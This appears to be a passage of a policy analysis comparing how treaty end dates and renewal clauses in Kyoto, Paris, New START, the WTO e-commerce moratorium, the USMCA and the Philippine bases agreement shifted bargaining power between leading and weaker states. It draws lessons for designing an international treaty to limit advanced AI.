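The Kyoto Protocol added emission targets to the 1992 UN climate convention. Article 3.1 required the industrialised states to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 percent below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012 (Centre for International Law, *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 1997). Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The protocol has no end date, so only the industrialised states' main duty was due to expire.

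Kyoto's drafters expected new targets to follow the first ones. Article 3.9 required the members to set them by amendment, and to start considering them at least seven years before the first period ended. But under Article 21.7, the members could change a state's target only with its written consent. So no majority could give Japan a second target against its will, and a state that did nothing would have no target from 2013.

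Kyoto's penalty for missing a target also depended on the state accepting another target. A state that emitted too much lost 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the following period. If it accepted no target for that period, it had no allowance to deduct from. Article 18 required an amendment to make such penalties legally binding, and the members never adopted one.

The Kyoto Protocol's rules on entry into force gave some industrialised states bargaining power. The protocol needed 55 members, including industrialised states that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced about 36 percent, signed but never ratified, so the protocol could not enter into force without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Developing countries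 did not have this bargaining power, because their emissions did not count towards the 55 percent.

Kyoto's fixed term did not stop states from complying while it lasted. All 36 countries that remained bound by their targets to the end of 2012 met them, although some bought credits to do so, and the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe had made the task much easier for others.

### A second period without the largest emitters

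In 2005, developing countries began pressing for a second Kyoto period. They wanted to keep a treaty that put binding targets on rich countries alone, while most rich countries wanted a new one that also covered China and India. African delegations boycotted part of the talks in Barcelona in November 2009, and developing countries briefly halted the Copenhagen summit a month later because they feared the rich countries meant to abandon Kyoto. The protests secured more time for negotiating the targets but did not produce new ones.

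In December 2010 Russia and Japan each gave written notice that they would not take on a second Kyoto target. Japan argued that it made little sense to renew limits that left out both the United States and China.

At Durban in December 2011, the European Union agreed to a second Kyoto period in return for a decision that all countries would negotiate a new agreement with legal force, to take effect in 2020. The EU's own laws already required a 20 percent cut by 2020, and it took on the same figure under Kyoto, so the second period added little to its obligations.

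Canada gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol a few days after Durban, on 15 December 2011. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but they were far above that. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars in foreign credits. Article 27 required only a year's notice, so Canada left sixteen days before the commitment period ended and never had to account for missing its target.

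The members adopted the second set of targets at Doha on 8 December 2012, about three weeks before the first set expired. The United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012) lists targets for 37 countries and the European Union but leaves the entries for Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Russia blank. New Zealand stayed in the protocol but set itself a target under the parent convention instead.

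| | First period | Second period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 2008–2012 | 2013–2020 |
| Combined target for the states taking part | At least 5 percent below 1990 | At least 18 percent below 1990 |
| Large emitters with no target in force | United States, China, India | The same, plus Japan, Russia and Canada |
| Approximate share of world emissions covered | A quarter | 15 percent or less |
| When the targets became binding | Before the period began | On its last day |

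The second targets became legally binding only when the amendment took effect, as IISD, a Canadian research institute, explains. Until then, states could apply them provisionally. The amendment needed acceptances from 144 states, three quarters of the protocol's members. Nigeria supplied the last one on 2 October 2020, within hours of the deadline, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The United Nations' official notice, *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020), states that the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, after the required ninety days.

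The states that had refused new targets caused only part of this delay. Since only 37 countries had targets, at least 107 of the 144 acceptances had to come from states without them, most of which had called for the second period. Many took years to ratify. The European Union did not finish ratifying until late 2017, and by then governments cared much more about the 2015 Paris Agreement.

### What the weaker side could withhold

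Developing countries had no emission limits under Kyoto, so they had none to suspend when the industrialised states' targets ran out. They could have threatened to emit more, but a small island state emits almost nothing and would suffer from any extra warming. By the test of leverage used for the NPT, Japan lost very little when its target lapsed, because the European Union went on cutting its emissions and Japan could still benefit from those cuts.

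Some developing countries did have leverage, because the industrialised states wanted them to agree to limit their future emissions. China had become the world's largest emitter by about 2007. The Durban bargain therefore depended more on the next treaty than on the old one's expiry date. China and India had most of the bargaining power, and the countries most exposed to climate change had the least.

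A few industrialised states also used conditional promises as leverage over developing countries. In notes to the Doha Amendment, the European Union offered to cut its emissions by 30 percent instead of 20 if other developed countries made comparable cuts and developing countries "contribute adequately". It never moved to the 30 percent target. Switzerland and Liechtenstein attached similar conditions to larger cuts. No clause let developing countries make any of their own duties conditional on industrialised states meeting their targets.

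In the talks that led to Paris, developing countries did obtain several things:

- **Money.** Rich countries set up the Green Climate Fund and promised to raise 100 billion dollars a year for developing countries by 2020. They reached that sum in 2022.
- **A stricter aim.** Small island states got the members to agree to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.
- **An article on loss and damage.** It recognises harm from climate change that countries cannot prevent, though the decision adopting the agreement rules out using it as a basis for liability or compensation.

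In return they gave up targets that bound only rich countries. Under the Paris Agreement every state chooses its own target, faces no penalty for missing it, and submits a new one every five years. Finke reports that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their latest plans, which were due in February, by September 2025.

Developing countries arguably made a good trade, because the binding targets they gave up would have covered a small and shrinking share of world emissions. But they made it after the industrialised states' duties had mostly lapsed, when they had little choice. A group that negotiates a replacement while the leading states are still bound would start from a better position.

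### The US exits from Paris

The Paris Agreement has no end date, so a leading state can end its obligations only by withdrawing. As under Kyoto, a state must have been a party for three years before it can give notice, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later.

| | First US exit | Second US exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President Trump announced it | June 2017 | January 2025 |
| The United States gave notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
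| It took effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Time from announcement to exit | 41 months | 12 months |

The Paris Agreement's three-year wait before a country could give notice explains most of the difference between Trump's two withdrawals. In 2017 the agreement was so new that he could not complete the withdrawal until the day after the election he lost. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was out for only 107 days. By 2025 the wait had ended, and the notice period took only one year of a four-year term. A leader's promise is therefore more likely to survive a change of government if the earliest possible exit comes after the next election.

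Membership did not make the United States meet its commitments, however. It remained a party for three more years after 2017, when the Trump administration began undoing domestic climate rules and stopped paying into the Green Climate Fund, which had received 1 billion of the 3 billion dollars President Obama had pledged. A long notice period helps the other members only if they have something to bargain with. According to Finke, no other state has used the exit clause. This suggests that the agreement is durable, but it also means that the United States could leave and still benefit from other states' emission cuts.

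### New START runs out

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year, and they exchanged data on their forces twice a year.

The first deadline, at the end of the ten-year term, gave each side some leverage over the other. In 2020 the Trump administration withheld agreement to an extension while it sought a broader deal that would include China and all types of warhead. In October Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads for a year if the United States did the same and extended the treaty. The two governments could not agree on how to verify a freeze, and China refused to join. After President Biden took office, they extended New START for the maximum of five years without new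 conditions.

That left no further extension to bargain over. Dumbacher, in *Nukes Without Limits*, a discussion with arms control specialists, notes that the treaty was designed for only one extension. A replacement would have needed long negotiations and the US Senate's consent. Relations were also much worse by then. Russia had suspended the treaty in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits.

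In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026.

The United States objected that New START left out too many weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that it did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. He also told a disarmament meeting in Geneva that, because China was building up its arsenal, a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026). Two leading AI states that limited themselves could face the same problem if a third state began to catch up.

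### What has survived since February 2026

| Part of New START | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on deployed weapons | Russia says it will observe them for as long as the United States does; the United States has made no matching promise |
| Inspections | None since March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted them |
| Exchanges of data on forces | None since 2023 |
| Talks on a replacement | The two sides and China have promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable |

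Russia's position on the limits changed within a week. When the treaty expired, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) declared that neither side was still bound by "any obligations or symmetrical declarations". On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits, though "only as long as the United States" did the same, as translated in CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. Because this is only a statement of policy, Russia can drop it at any time, without the three months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal.

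Neither government has openly broken the old limits. The American force was close to them when the treaty ended. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* counts more than 1,550 warheads on nearly 700 missiles and bombers, and describes a build-up as possible but not inevitable. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for the treaty's end but conceded that it was not yet talking about adding warheads, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. He had good reason to report an American build-up if he could. But without inspections or shared data neither side can be sure of the other, because satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside each missile.

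Both states could also expand their deployed arsenals quickly. New START limited deployed weapons but let each side keep others in storage, and DiNanno pointed out that the United States could use this reserve if the president ordered it. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, warned the Senate that Russia might be able to add stored warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. An AI treaty with an end date would have a similar weakness. Finke expects that if developers thought such a treaty would lapse, they would spend its last years preparing to expand. A limit on training runs, for example, would not stop a company from collecting chips and building data centres to use once the limit expired.

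*Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) confirms that no negotiations on a new treaty were under way in July. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement. It did note, as a possible change, that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with what the three had agreed,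 according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

New START was the two largest nuclear powers' main basis for claiming that they were keeping their disarmament promise under the NPT, but they were its only parties. The NPT's more than 180 non-nuclear-weapon states had no right under New START to ask for an extension or object when it lapsed, and their own promise never to acquire nuclear weapons stayed in force. If the United States and China limited advanced AI in a separate bilateral agreement, the members of a wider AI treaty would be in the same position.

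### Whose duties end?

Kyoto and New START both released leading states on a set date, but with different effects on what those states could expect from others. A leader that lets its duties end saves whatever they cost it (C). It also loses whatever other states stop doing as a result. Say the restraint of the other leaders is worth R to it, and the restraint of the weaker parties is worth W. It has a reason to renew if

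R + W > C

where R and W include only restraint that would really end along with its own.

For Japan in 2012, W and R were both close to zero, because the European Union would continue without Japan and developing countries had no targets. For the United States and Russia in 2026, W was zero but R was not. Each still wants the other to stay near the old limits, which is probably the main reason those limits have lasted ten months beyond New START.

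In an AI treaty, the leaders would probably value the weaker parties' restraint at least somewhat. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a leader loses 5 from its own limits, gains 4 from the other leader's restraint and gains 2 from the weaker parties' restraint. If everyone's duties end on the same date, letting them lapse would make the leader lose 6 to regain 5, so it should renew. If the weaker parties' promise has no end date, the leader would lose only 4, so it should let its own limits lapse. The weaker parties would then be worse off than under the NPT, because they would still be bound while the leaders would no longer have any limits to break.

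A treaty could end up with one-sided expiry without anyone openly proposing it. The Kyoto Protocol was permanent, but the targets in its annex had end dates. An AI treaty might similarly have permanent articles, including the ban on new developers, and a technical annex that capped the leaders' computing power for five years. The time limit would be reasonable, since any cap chosen today will soon be out of date. Weaker parties could accept the annex and still protect themselves by putting the same end date on their own promises, or by insisting that the old caps stay in force until the members agree on new ones. If Kyoto's targets had continued by default, Japan and Russia would have had to negotiate their way out or withdraw openly, as Canada did.

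Continuing caps would suit most weaker parties better than a common end date, which would also free their neighbours to build dangerous systems. Leading states would probably resist, because a cap that no longer suited them would last until the others agreed to change it. A common end date may be easier to obtain, but it adds little pressure if the leaders think the weaker parties could not build advanced AI anyway. In the example, if the weaker parties' restraint were worth only half a point to the leader, the leader would let the whole treaty lapse, because it would lose 4.5 points and save 5.

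## Trade rules that must be renewed: the WTO e-commerce moratorium and the USMCA

Two trade arrangements came up for renewal in 2026, and neither was renewed. In March, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) failed to extend a ban on digital customs duties that the United States wanted to keep. In July, the United States refused to extend its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada (the USMCA), which both neighbours wanted to keep. Unlike the 1995 vote on the NPT, each renewal needed every member's consent, so a single state could block it. This allowed weaker states to withhold something the United States wanted at the WTO, and allowed the United States to do the same to Mexico and Canada under the USMCA.

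### The ban on digital customs duties

In 1998 WTO members declared that they would continue not charging customs duties on "electronic transmissions". They did not define the term, but the law firm Hogan Lovells gives streaming services and digital downloads as examples. Diplomats call this ban the e-commerce moratorium because it was temporary and members had to keep renewing it.

The moratorium mostly benefits states with large digital industries, above all the United States. Their companies can sell films, games and software abroad without paying duty, and their governments give up little revenue because they import fewer of these products. Countries that mainly import them lose more revenue as more products go digital. A government that once charged duty on a film imported on disc cannot charge it when viewers stream the same film from abroad.

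India and South Africa made this argument in joint papers from 2018 on. They also objected to losing a way to protect young digital industries. Indonesia held that the moratorium covered only the transmission, not its content. In 2018 it added software and other digital goods to its list of customs duties, at a rate of zero for the time being.

Estimates of the lost revenue seem to differ widely. In 2019, Rashmi Banga, an economist at the UN trade body UNCTAD, put the potential loss at about 10 billion dollars a year, nearly all of it borne by developing countries. In 2023, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, put it at about 0.1 percent of government revenue on average. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, calculated that if India charged duties, it would lose 49 times as much in economic output as it would collect in revenue, because more expensive digital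 products would hurt the firms that use them.

Banga's and the OECD's figures are closer than they look, since 10 billion dollars is about 0.1 percent of the revenue that developing countries' governments collect. Banga's figure also assumed the highest duties that WTO rules allow, and many governments charge less. Governments could still apply value-added tax to digital sales under the moratorium. For most objectors, the right to charge duties was probably worth more in negotiations than as a source of revenue.

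### What the objectors got at each renewal

WTO members usually renewed the e-commerce moratorium together with a second one, which barred certain complaints under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS. Without it, a government could challenge another member's measure that broke no rule but deprived that government of benefits it had expected. India and other developing countries feared such cases over medicines, while the United States wanted to be able to bring them.

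| Meeting | E-commerce moratorium | What objectors got at the same time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, 1998 | Agreed until the next conference | A work programme on e-commerce |
| Seattle, 1999 | No decision, because the conference collapsed | Nothing |
| Doha, 2001 | Renewed | A pause on TRIPS complaints |
| Six conferences, 2005–2017 | Renewed each time, usually for about two years | The pause renewed each time |
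| Geneva, December 2019 | Renewed until the next conference | The pause, and structured talks on the moratorium |
| Geneva, June 2022 | Renewed until the next conference, with a backstop date of 31 March 2024 | The pause, more talks on scope and impact, and a limited waiver for Covid-19 vaccine patents |
| Abu Dhabi, March 2024 | Renewed until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first | The pause |
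| Yaoundé, March 2026 | Not renewed | Nothing |

*The WTO Limps Out of MC14*, published by the Washington trade association WITA, describes the moratorium as a useful "hostage" for members with aims in other areas. Those members usually gained little in return for extending it. The pause on TRIPS complaints only continued an existing practice, and the talks produced neither an agreed definition of electronic transmissions nor compensation for lost revenue.

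The vaccine decision of 2022 comes closest to a real concession. India and South Africa had asked in 2020 for a waiver covering Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests, and got a narrower one for vaccine patents. Ministers settled it in the same final round of bargaining as the moratorium, fisheries and food, so it is hard to say how much the threat to let the moratorium lapse contributed.

The United States also lobbied the objectors one at a time, as it had before the 1995 vote. In July 2025 Indonesia promised to support a permanent moratorium as part of a bilateral deal that lowered American tariffs.

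### The lapse at Yaoundé

When trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, on 26 March 2026, the United States, backed by the European Union and Japan, pushed for a long or permanent extension of the moratorium, which India and other developing countries opposed, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. By the end, Washington was willing to accept an extension to 31 December 2030. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members agreed to this and that Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The WTO has 166 members, so by this count India and South Africa had dropped their opposition. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the stalemate to the length of the extension, which suggests that a shorter one might have passed.

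The conference closed early on 30 March. The Daily Star's *WTO conference concludes without major agreements* reports that it adopted two minor decisions, on small economies and trade rules. It adopted no general declaration. According to IISD, a plan to reform the WTO depended on a deal over digital duties, so the plan stalled too. Ministers sent the draft decisions on reform, e-commerce, TRIPS complaints and the poorest countries back to Geneva. The moratorium ended on 30 March, going by the close of the conference, or on 31 March, going by the date set in 2024.

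Members have not revived the moratorium since. The WTO's General Council, which acts for ministers between conferences, discussed it on 5 and 6 October without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. A group of 67 members has gone ahead with its own e-commerce agreement, which includes a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. The United States had pushed hardest for the ban, but Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes how it joined three critics of the agreement in July. In October the United States criticised the WTO's head for accepting the agreement's deposit, while the European Union defended the decision to accept it.

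The lapse has probably changed little in practice so far. According to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), governments were unlikely to start charging duties immediately because doing so is difficult. Customs officers cannot inspect and value a download the way they can a container at a port.

The threat of lapse therefore produced some concessions, mostly small and on other subjects, and it moved the United States from seeking a permanent moratorium to accepting a term of less than five years. No gains have come yet from the lapse itself. Brazil and Turkey held out for something better instead of accepting what would have been the moratorium's longest extension, and eight months later they have neither a new offer nor an easy way to collect the duties.

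### The USMCA's review clause

The USMCA took effect on 1 July 2020 for a 16-year term. Under Article 34.7, the three governments review it after six years, and each head of government states in writing whether to extend it for another 16 years. If all three agree, the extension follows automatically. If any declines, the agreement stays in force, and the governments meet every year until they agree or it expires on 1 July 2036. Each member can also withdraw on six months' notice.

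The first Trump administration wanted a five-year sunset clause. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) recounts that Canada, Mexico and much of American business opposed this because it would make investment too uncertain. The compromise was Article 34.7, whose supporters expected regular reviews to keep the agreement up to date and politically accepted without the disruption of a firm end date.

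At the first USMCA review, on 1 July 2026, Mexico and Canada asked to extend the agreement for another 16 years. According to the Trade Representative's statement, which the law firm Thompson Hine (2026) reproduces, the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form". It first wanted to address the agreement's "shortcomings" and its own trade deficits with both countries. Brookings considers the review a procedural success but says it became entangled with American tariffs, migration, fentanyl and border security. The governments could have negotiated over all of these issues without a review.

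### What happened after the refusal

By August, the United States had begun formal talks on the USMCA with Mexico but not with Canada, according to the Canadian news site CKPGToday.

In July President Trump threatened Canada with new 50 percent tariffs unless it dropped its retaliation against earlier American tariffs. The two governments came close to a deal in August. According to S&P Global, the American offer included lower tariffs on steel, aluminium, cars and lumber, and an announcement of formal negotiations on the USMCA. The United States was therefore offering, as a concession, to start talks on an agreement that Canada had already asked to extend.

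Prime Minister Mark Carney refused. He called American demands, including weaker protections for language, culture and sovereignty, "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2026). The American tariffs took effect on 22 August on about $20 billion of annual imports from Canada, and Canada imposed its own on a similar amount of American goods. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that the American tariffs were still in place in early November.

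Mexico was more accommodating. Its president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said in October that her priority was to lower American tariffs on cars, steel and aluminium and avoid new ones during the review, according to Xinhua's *Trade deal with U.S., Canada still in effect* (2026). El Financiero's *Trump pidió a México reducir déficit comercial para renovar T-MEC* (2026) reports that in November Trump asked Mexico to reduce its trade surplus with the United States in return for renewing the USMCA, and that Mexico promised to buy more American goods. This is the clearest sign that the United States used the renewal itself as leverage.

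Mexico has not yet obtained the renewal. On 4 December Sheinbaum said the deal the two governments planned to sign at the G20 summit concerned tariffs and would not replace the USMCA (Mejía, 2026, *Acuerdo que se firmará con EU en el G-20 es sobre aranceles*). If they sign it, Mexico will have made concessions to reduce tariffs that the United States imposed after the USMCA took effect. The United States could still demand concessions in return for an extension at the next yearly review. In September, Baker Pineda warned that Mexico's concessions could become the baseline for later talks (2026, *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?*).

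### The cost of uncertainty

Legally, little changed on 1 July, because the agreement could run for another ten years. The refusal still hurt Mexico and Canada, because investors have to guess how long they will be able to sell to the United States on good terms. Tapia (2026) argues in *El reto de México es cerrar un acuerdo arancelario* that companies care about how long they can count on tariff relief as well as how far the tariff falls.

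Suppose a car-parts plant in Mexico costs K to build and earns a each year that it can export freely to the United States. If the chance of losing that access is h each year, access will last 1/h years on average. Leaving aside interest and wear, the plant is worth building only if

a / h > K

Say the plant costs 100 and earns 8 a year until it loses access. If the chance of losing access is one in twenty each year, its expected total earnings are 160, so the company builds it. If the chance rises to one in ten, expected earnings fall to 80 and the company does not build it. Mexico then loses the plant even if the United States never ends the agreement.

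The company might build in the United States instead, where it would not have to worry about access to the American market. The uncertainty could then bring the United States the investment that its neighbours lose, and Washington would be in no hurry to end it. American firms would still be hurt, since many rely on parts from Mexico and Canada, which is why much of American business opposed a hard sunset. But Mexico and Canada send most of their exports to the United States, while only about a third of American exports go to the two of them combined.

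It is harder to know how much the review clause added to American bargaining power. In July the United States replaced the legal basis for tariffs on about 60 countries, most of which had no agreement with it up for renewal. Its large market would have given it leverage over Mexico and Canada even without the clause. The clause gave it a regular occasion to ask for more and an extension it could withhold.

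The agreement also continued to protect its weaker members. Mexico's economy minister said in July that over 80 percent of Mexican exports would stay exempt from the new tariffs because they met the USMCA's rules, according to Xinhua's *Mexico reports progress in trilateral trade pact review* (2026). If the United States' refusal had ended the agreement at once, Mexico would have had to bargain without that protection. The United States can still withdraw on six months' notice, though, so the ten years of continued membership are not guaranteed.

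### Who can afford to wait?

By the earlier test of leverage, Brazil's refusal at the WTO was credible. Brazil could regain the right to charge duties and still keep the rate at zero, so it had little to lose from a lapse (L was at least close to N). Most NPT members in 1995 had more to lose if that treaty lapsed. But the United States did not lose much at the WTO either. Several of its trade agreements, including the USMCA, ban digital duties, and it could answer a new duty with tariffs. Both sides can wait, which may be why the deadlock has lasted.

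In North America, Mexico and Canada stand to lose most if the agreement lapses, and the United States can wait longest. In August, Trump said of Canada that "they don't have anything that we have to have" (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). He may have been exaggerating, but the test depends on what the stronger side believes. Waiting could become harder for him because his party did badly in November's midterm elections and the tariffs on Canadian goods raise prices for American buyers.

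China did better against the same government in 2025, although it had no treaty clause to invoke. It interrupted exports of rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need, and Trump then lowered his triple-digit tariffs on Chinese goods (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). China had leverage because the United States could not easily replace those minerals.

An AI treaty could put weaker parties in Mexico's position if it gave them access to chips or advanced models for a fixed term. Hospitals, schools and companies would build their work around that access, and their governments would find it very hard to give up when the term ended. A leading state could then refuse a long extension, offer yearly reviews and ask each time for concessions on trade or military bases. The weaker parties would be safer if their access had no end date and the leaders could not cut it off at short notice.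 They could also try to require periodic renewal of something the leaders want, such as permission to run larger training projects.

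## Where the weaker side was paid: Philippine bases and the ozone fund

The United States could wait out Mexico and Canada because it needed them less than they needed it. In two older bargains, the weaker side controlled something the leading states could not easily replace. The Philippines owned the land under the largest American bases overseas. India and China could have undone much of rich countries' work to protect the ozone layer by supplying their people with cheap refrigerators. The leading states paid in both cases, but only the Philippines relied on an end date.

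### How the base agreement got an end date

In 1947 the newly independent Philippines gave the United States, its former ruler, the use of military bases for 99 years. The most important were Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay. In 1966 the two governments cut the term to 25 years from 16 September of that year. The agreement would continue after September 1991, but either government could then end it on one year's notice, so the new term was not quite a sunset clause (Supreme Court of the Philippines, *Exchange of Notes Constituting an Agreement Amending Article XXIX*, 1966).

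In January 1979 the governments added regular reviews, agreeing to a "complete and thorough review" every fifth year that would cover the agreement's duration as well as how they carried it out. The United Nations' *Exchange of Notes Constituting an Agreement Further Amending the Above-Mentioned Agreement* (1980) also reproduces a letter that President Carter sent President Ferdinand Marcos three days before the amendment. Carter promised that his administration would make its "best effort" to obtain $500 million for the Philippines over five years, half of it as credit for buying military equipment. The promise was not part of the agreement, and Congress could refuse the money.

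### What the reviews earned

American officials called the payments aid, while Filipinos called them rent, according to Country Studies' *Political Economy of United States Military Bases*, which is also the source for the first three sums below.

| Year | American pledge | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | $500 million over five years | $100 million |
| 1983 | $900 million over five years | $180 million |
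| 1988 | $962 million over two years | $481 million |
| 1991 (treaty rejected) | Rent for Subic Bay alone | $203 million |

The yearly pledge nearly quintupled between 1979 and 1988, as the fixed term neared its end. Congress and the Reagan administration had already raised aid after Corazon Aquino replaced Marcos in 1986, to help her new democracy survive, so not all of the increase was due to the bases. Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Patience Growing Thin in Haggling Over Bases in the Philippines* estimated that the United States would pay about $1.7 billion over the five years for which it had pledged $900 million. Aid was $403 million in 1988 but was due to fall to $303 million the next year.

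The 1988 talks give a better measure of what bargaining itself achieved. The United States first offered $360 million a year, according to Time's *The Philippines*. After nearly seven months of talks, it raised the offer by a third, to $481 million, and added $355 million in soft loans and financial guarantees. The Philippines had asked for $2.4 billion and got 40 percent of that in direct assistance.

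Before 1991 the Philippines could not lawfully end the agreement on its own, but it threatened to anyway. A former American diplomat recalled in an interview published by ADST, an oral history association, that the Marcos government would "periodically threaten to kick us out and lease the bases to the Soviets". A host government can also make a base hard to run without ending the agreement.

The Philippines found it harder to collect the money than to obtain the pledges. The Heritage Foundation's *The Future of U.S. Policy Toward the Philippines* reports that by early 1990 the Philippine government was demanding that Washington honour its promise of $481 million, and that Aquino was threatening to give notice.

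### The Senate vote of September 1991

The Philippine constitution of 1987 changed the default outcome by requiring foreign bases to leave after September 1991 unless the Philippine Senate approved a new treaty. Approval took two thirds of the 23 senators, so eight could block it. This gave Aquino's negotiators a good argument for a higher price, since they could say that the Senate would reject a poor deal. It also meant that Aquino could not accept a deal without the Senate's support.

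In May 1990 the Philippine government gave notice that the bases agreement would end on 16 September 1991. The United States had long held that the one-year notice period could begin only on that date, which would let its forces stay until September 1992. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) had already reported this disagreement.

The Philippines was seeking $825 million a year from the United States for six facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), when Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991 and covered Clark Air Base in ash. The United States gave up Clark, though Pentagon leaders had insisted "almost to the bitter end" that both Clark and Subic Bay were essential, according to the Cato Institute. In August the two governments signed a treaty letting the US Navy stay at Subic Bay for ten more years at $203 million a year. The Bush administration refused to negotiate further.

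On 16 September the Senate rejected the treaty by 12 votes to 11, leaving it five votes short. A few of the senators who voted against it thought the money was too little, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Building US-Philippine Ties On More Than Military Bases*, while Senator Rene Saguisag called the issue "a question of respect, not of money". Simbulan (2018), in *The Historic Senate Vote of 16 September 1991*, credits the rejection to a long campaign by the movement against nuclear weapons and foreign bases. Simbulan worked in the Senate at the time and sympathised with that movement. Opinion polls suggested that most Filipinos wanted the bases to stay, mainly for economic reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aquino Urges Vote to Put Bases Issue Before the People* (1991).

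Senators who wanted more money may have expected a better offer, but none came. Aquino proposed a referendum, dropped the idea in October and offered the Americans three years to leave. Both governments wanted that schedule, but the talks failed in December. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the failed Soviet coup in August was a major reason for Washington's tougher position. The Philippines then gave the Americans a year's notice to leave, and their last ship left Subic Bay in November 1992.

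### What the refusal cost

The threat to end the agreement had helped the Philippines obtain pledges of nearly $2.4 billion between 1979 and 1988. Carrying it out cost the country most of what the new treaty offered:

- **Rent.** The United States would have paid $203 million a year for nine years, or about $1.8 billion, after a first year on separate terms.
- **Jobs.** The naval base provided about 40,000 jobs in an area with high unemployment.
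- **A clean-up.** The United States had promised to clean up Clark before returning it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). GAO (1992), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the old agreement made the United States liable for none of the pollution at either base.

The eruption had ended the jobs and rent at Clark before the Senate voted, so their loss was not a result of the vote. Subic Bay recovered better than many people had feared. It became a free port and eventually employed more people than the base had.

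The United States lost an excellent harbour and repair yard, but it could move ships and aircraft to Japan, Guam and Singapore. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, so the term set in 1966 ended when the bases were worth less to the United States than they had been for decades. If the term had ended in 1981, the Philippines would probably have got a much better price. A fixed date gives the weaker party a chance to bargain, but nobody can know 25 years ahead whether it will be a good time.

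American forces came back after China occupied Mischief Reef, near the Philippine island of Palawan, in the mid-1990s. The Philippines turned to its old ally again and signed a Visiting Forces Agreement in 1998, according to The Diplomat's *Former US Bases in the Philippines Prompt Mixed Feelings* (2020). The Senate approved it by 18 votes to 5 in May 1999, according to the Inquirer's *What Went Before*. The agreement covers visiting troops and does not give the United States permanent bases. A further agreement in 2014 lets American forces build facilities and store equipment at Philippine bases without paying rent. Its first term was ten years, and it now continues until one side gives a year's notice. The Philippines therefore has more control than before 1991 but receives no rent, partly because it now wants American protection more.

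The right to leave still had some value. President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice in February 2020 that he would end the Visiting Forces Agreement, repeatedly suspended the notice, and withdrew it in July 2021. He later linked that decision to American donations of Covid-19 vaccines.

The Philippines gained more from the end date of its bases agreement than the non-aligned members of the NPT gained from that treaty's end date. It controlled the bases alone, so the United States could not get around it by winning a majority of other governments, and refusal meant that the United States lost the bases. But the Philippines was selling a service, and the United States was already using the bases as agreed. The payments are therefore good evidence that a deadline can raise a price, but weaker evidence that it can make a leading state keep a promise. The dispute over the unpaid part of the 1988 pledge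 is evidence against the latter.

### India and China hold out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans. They rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised states agreed to cut their use of CFCs. Developing countries could delay their own cuts for ten years, during which they could use up to 0.3 kilograms per person each year.

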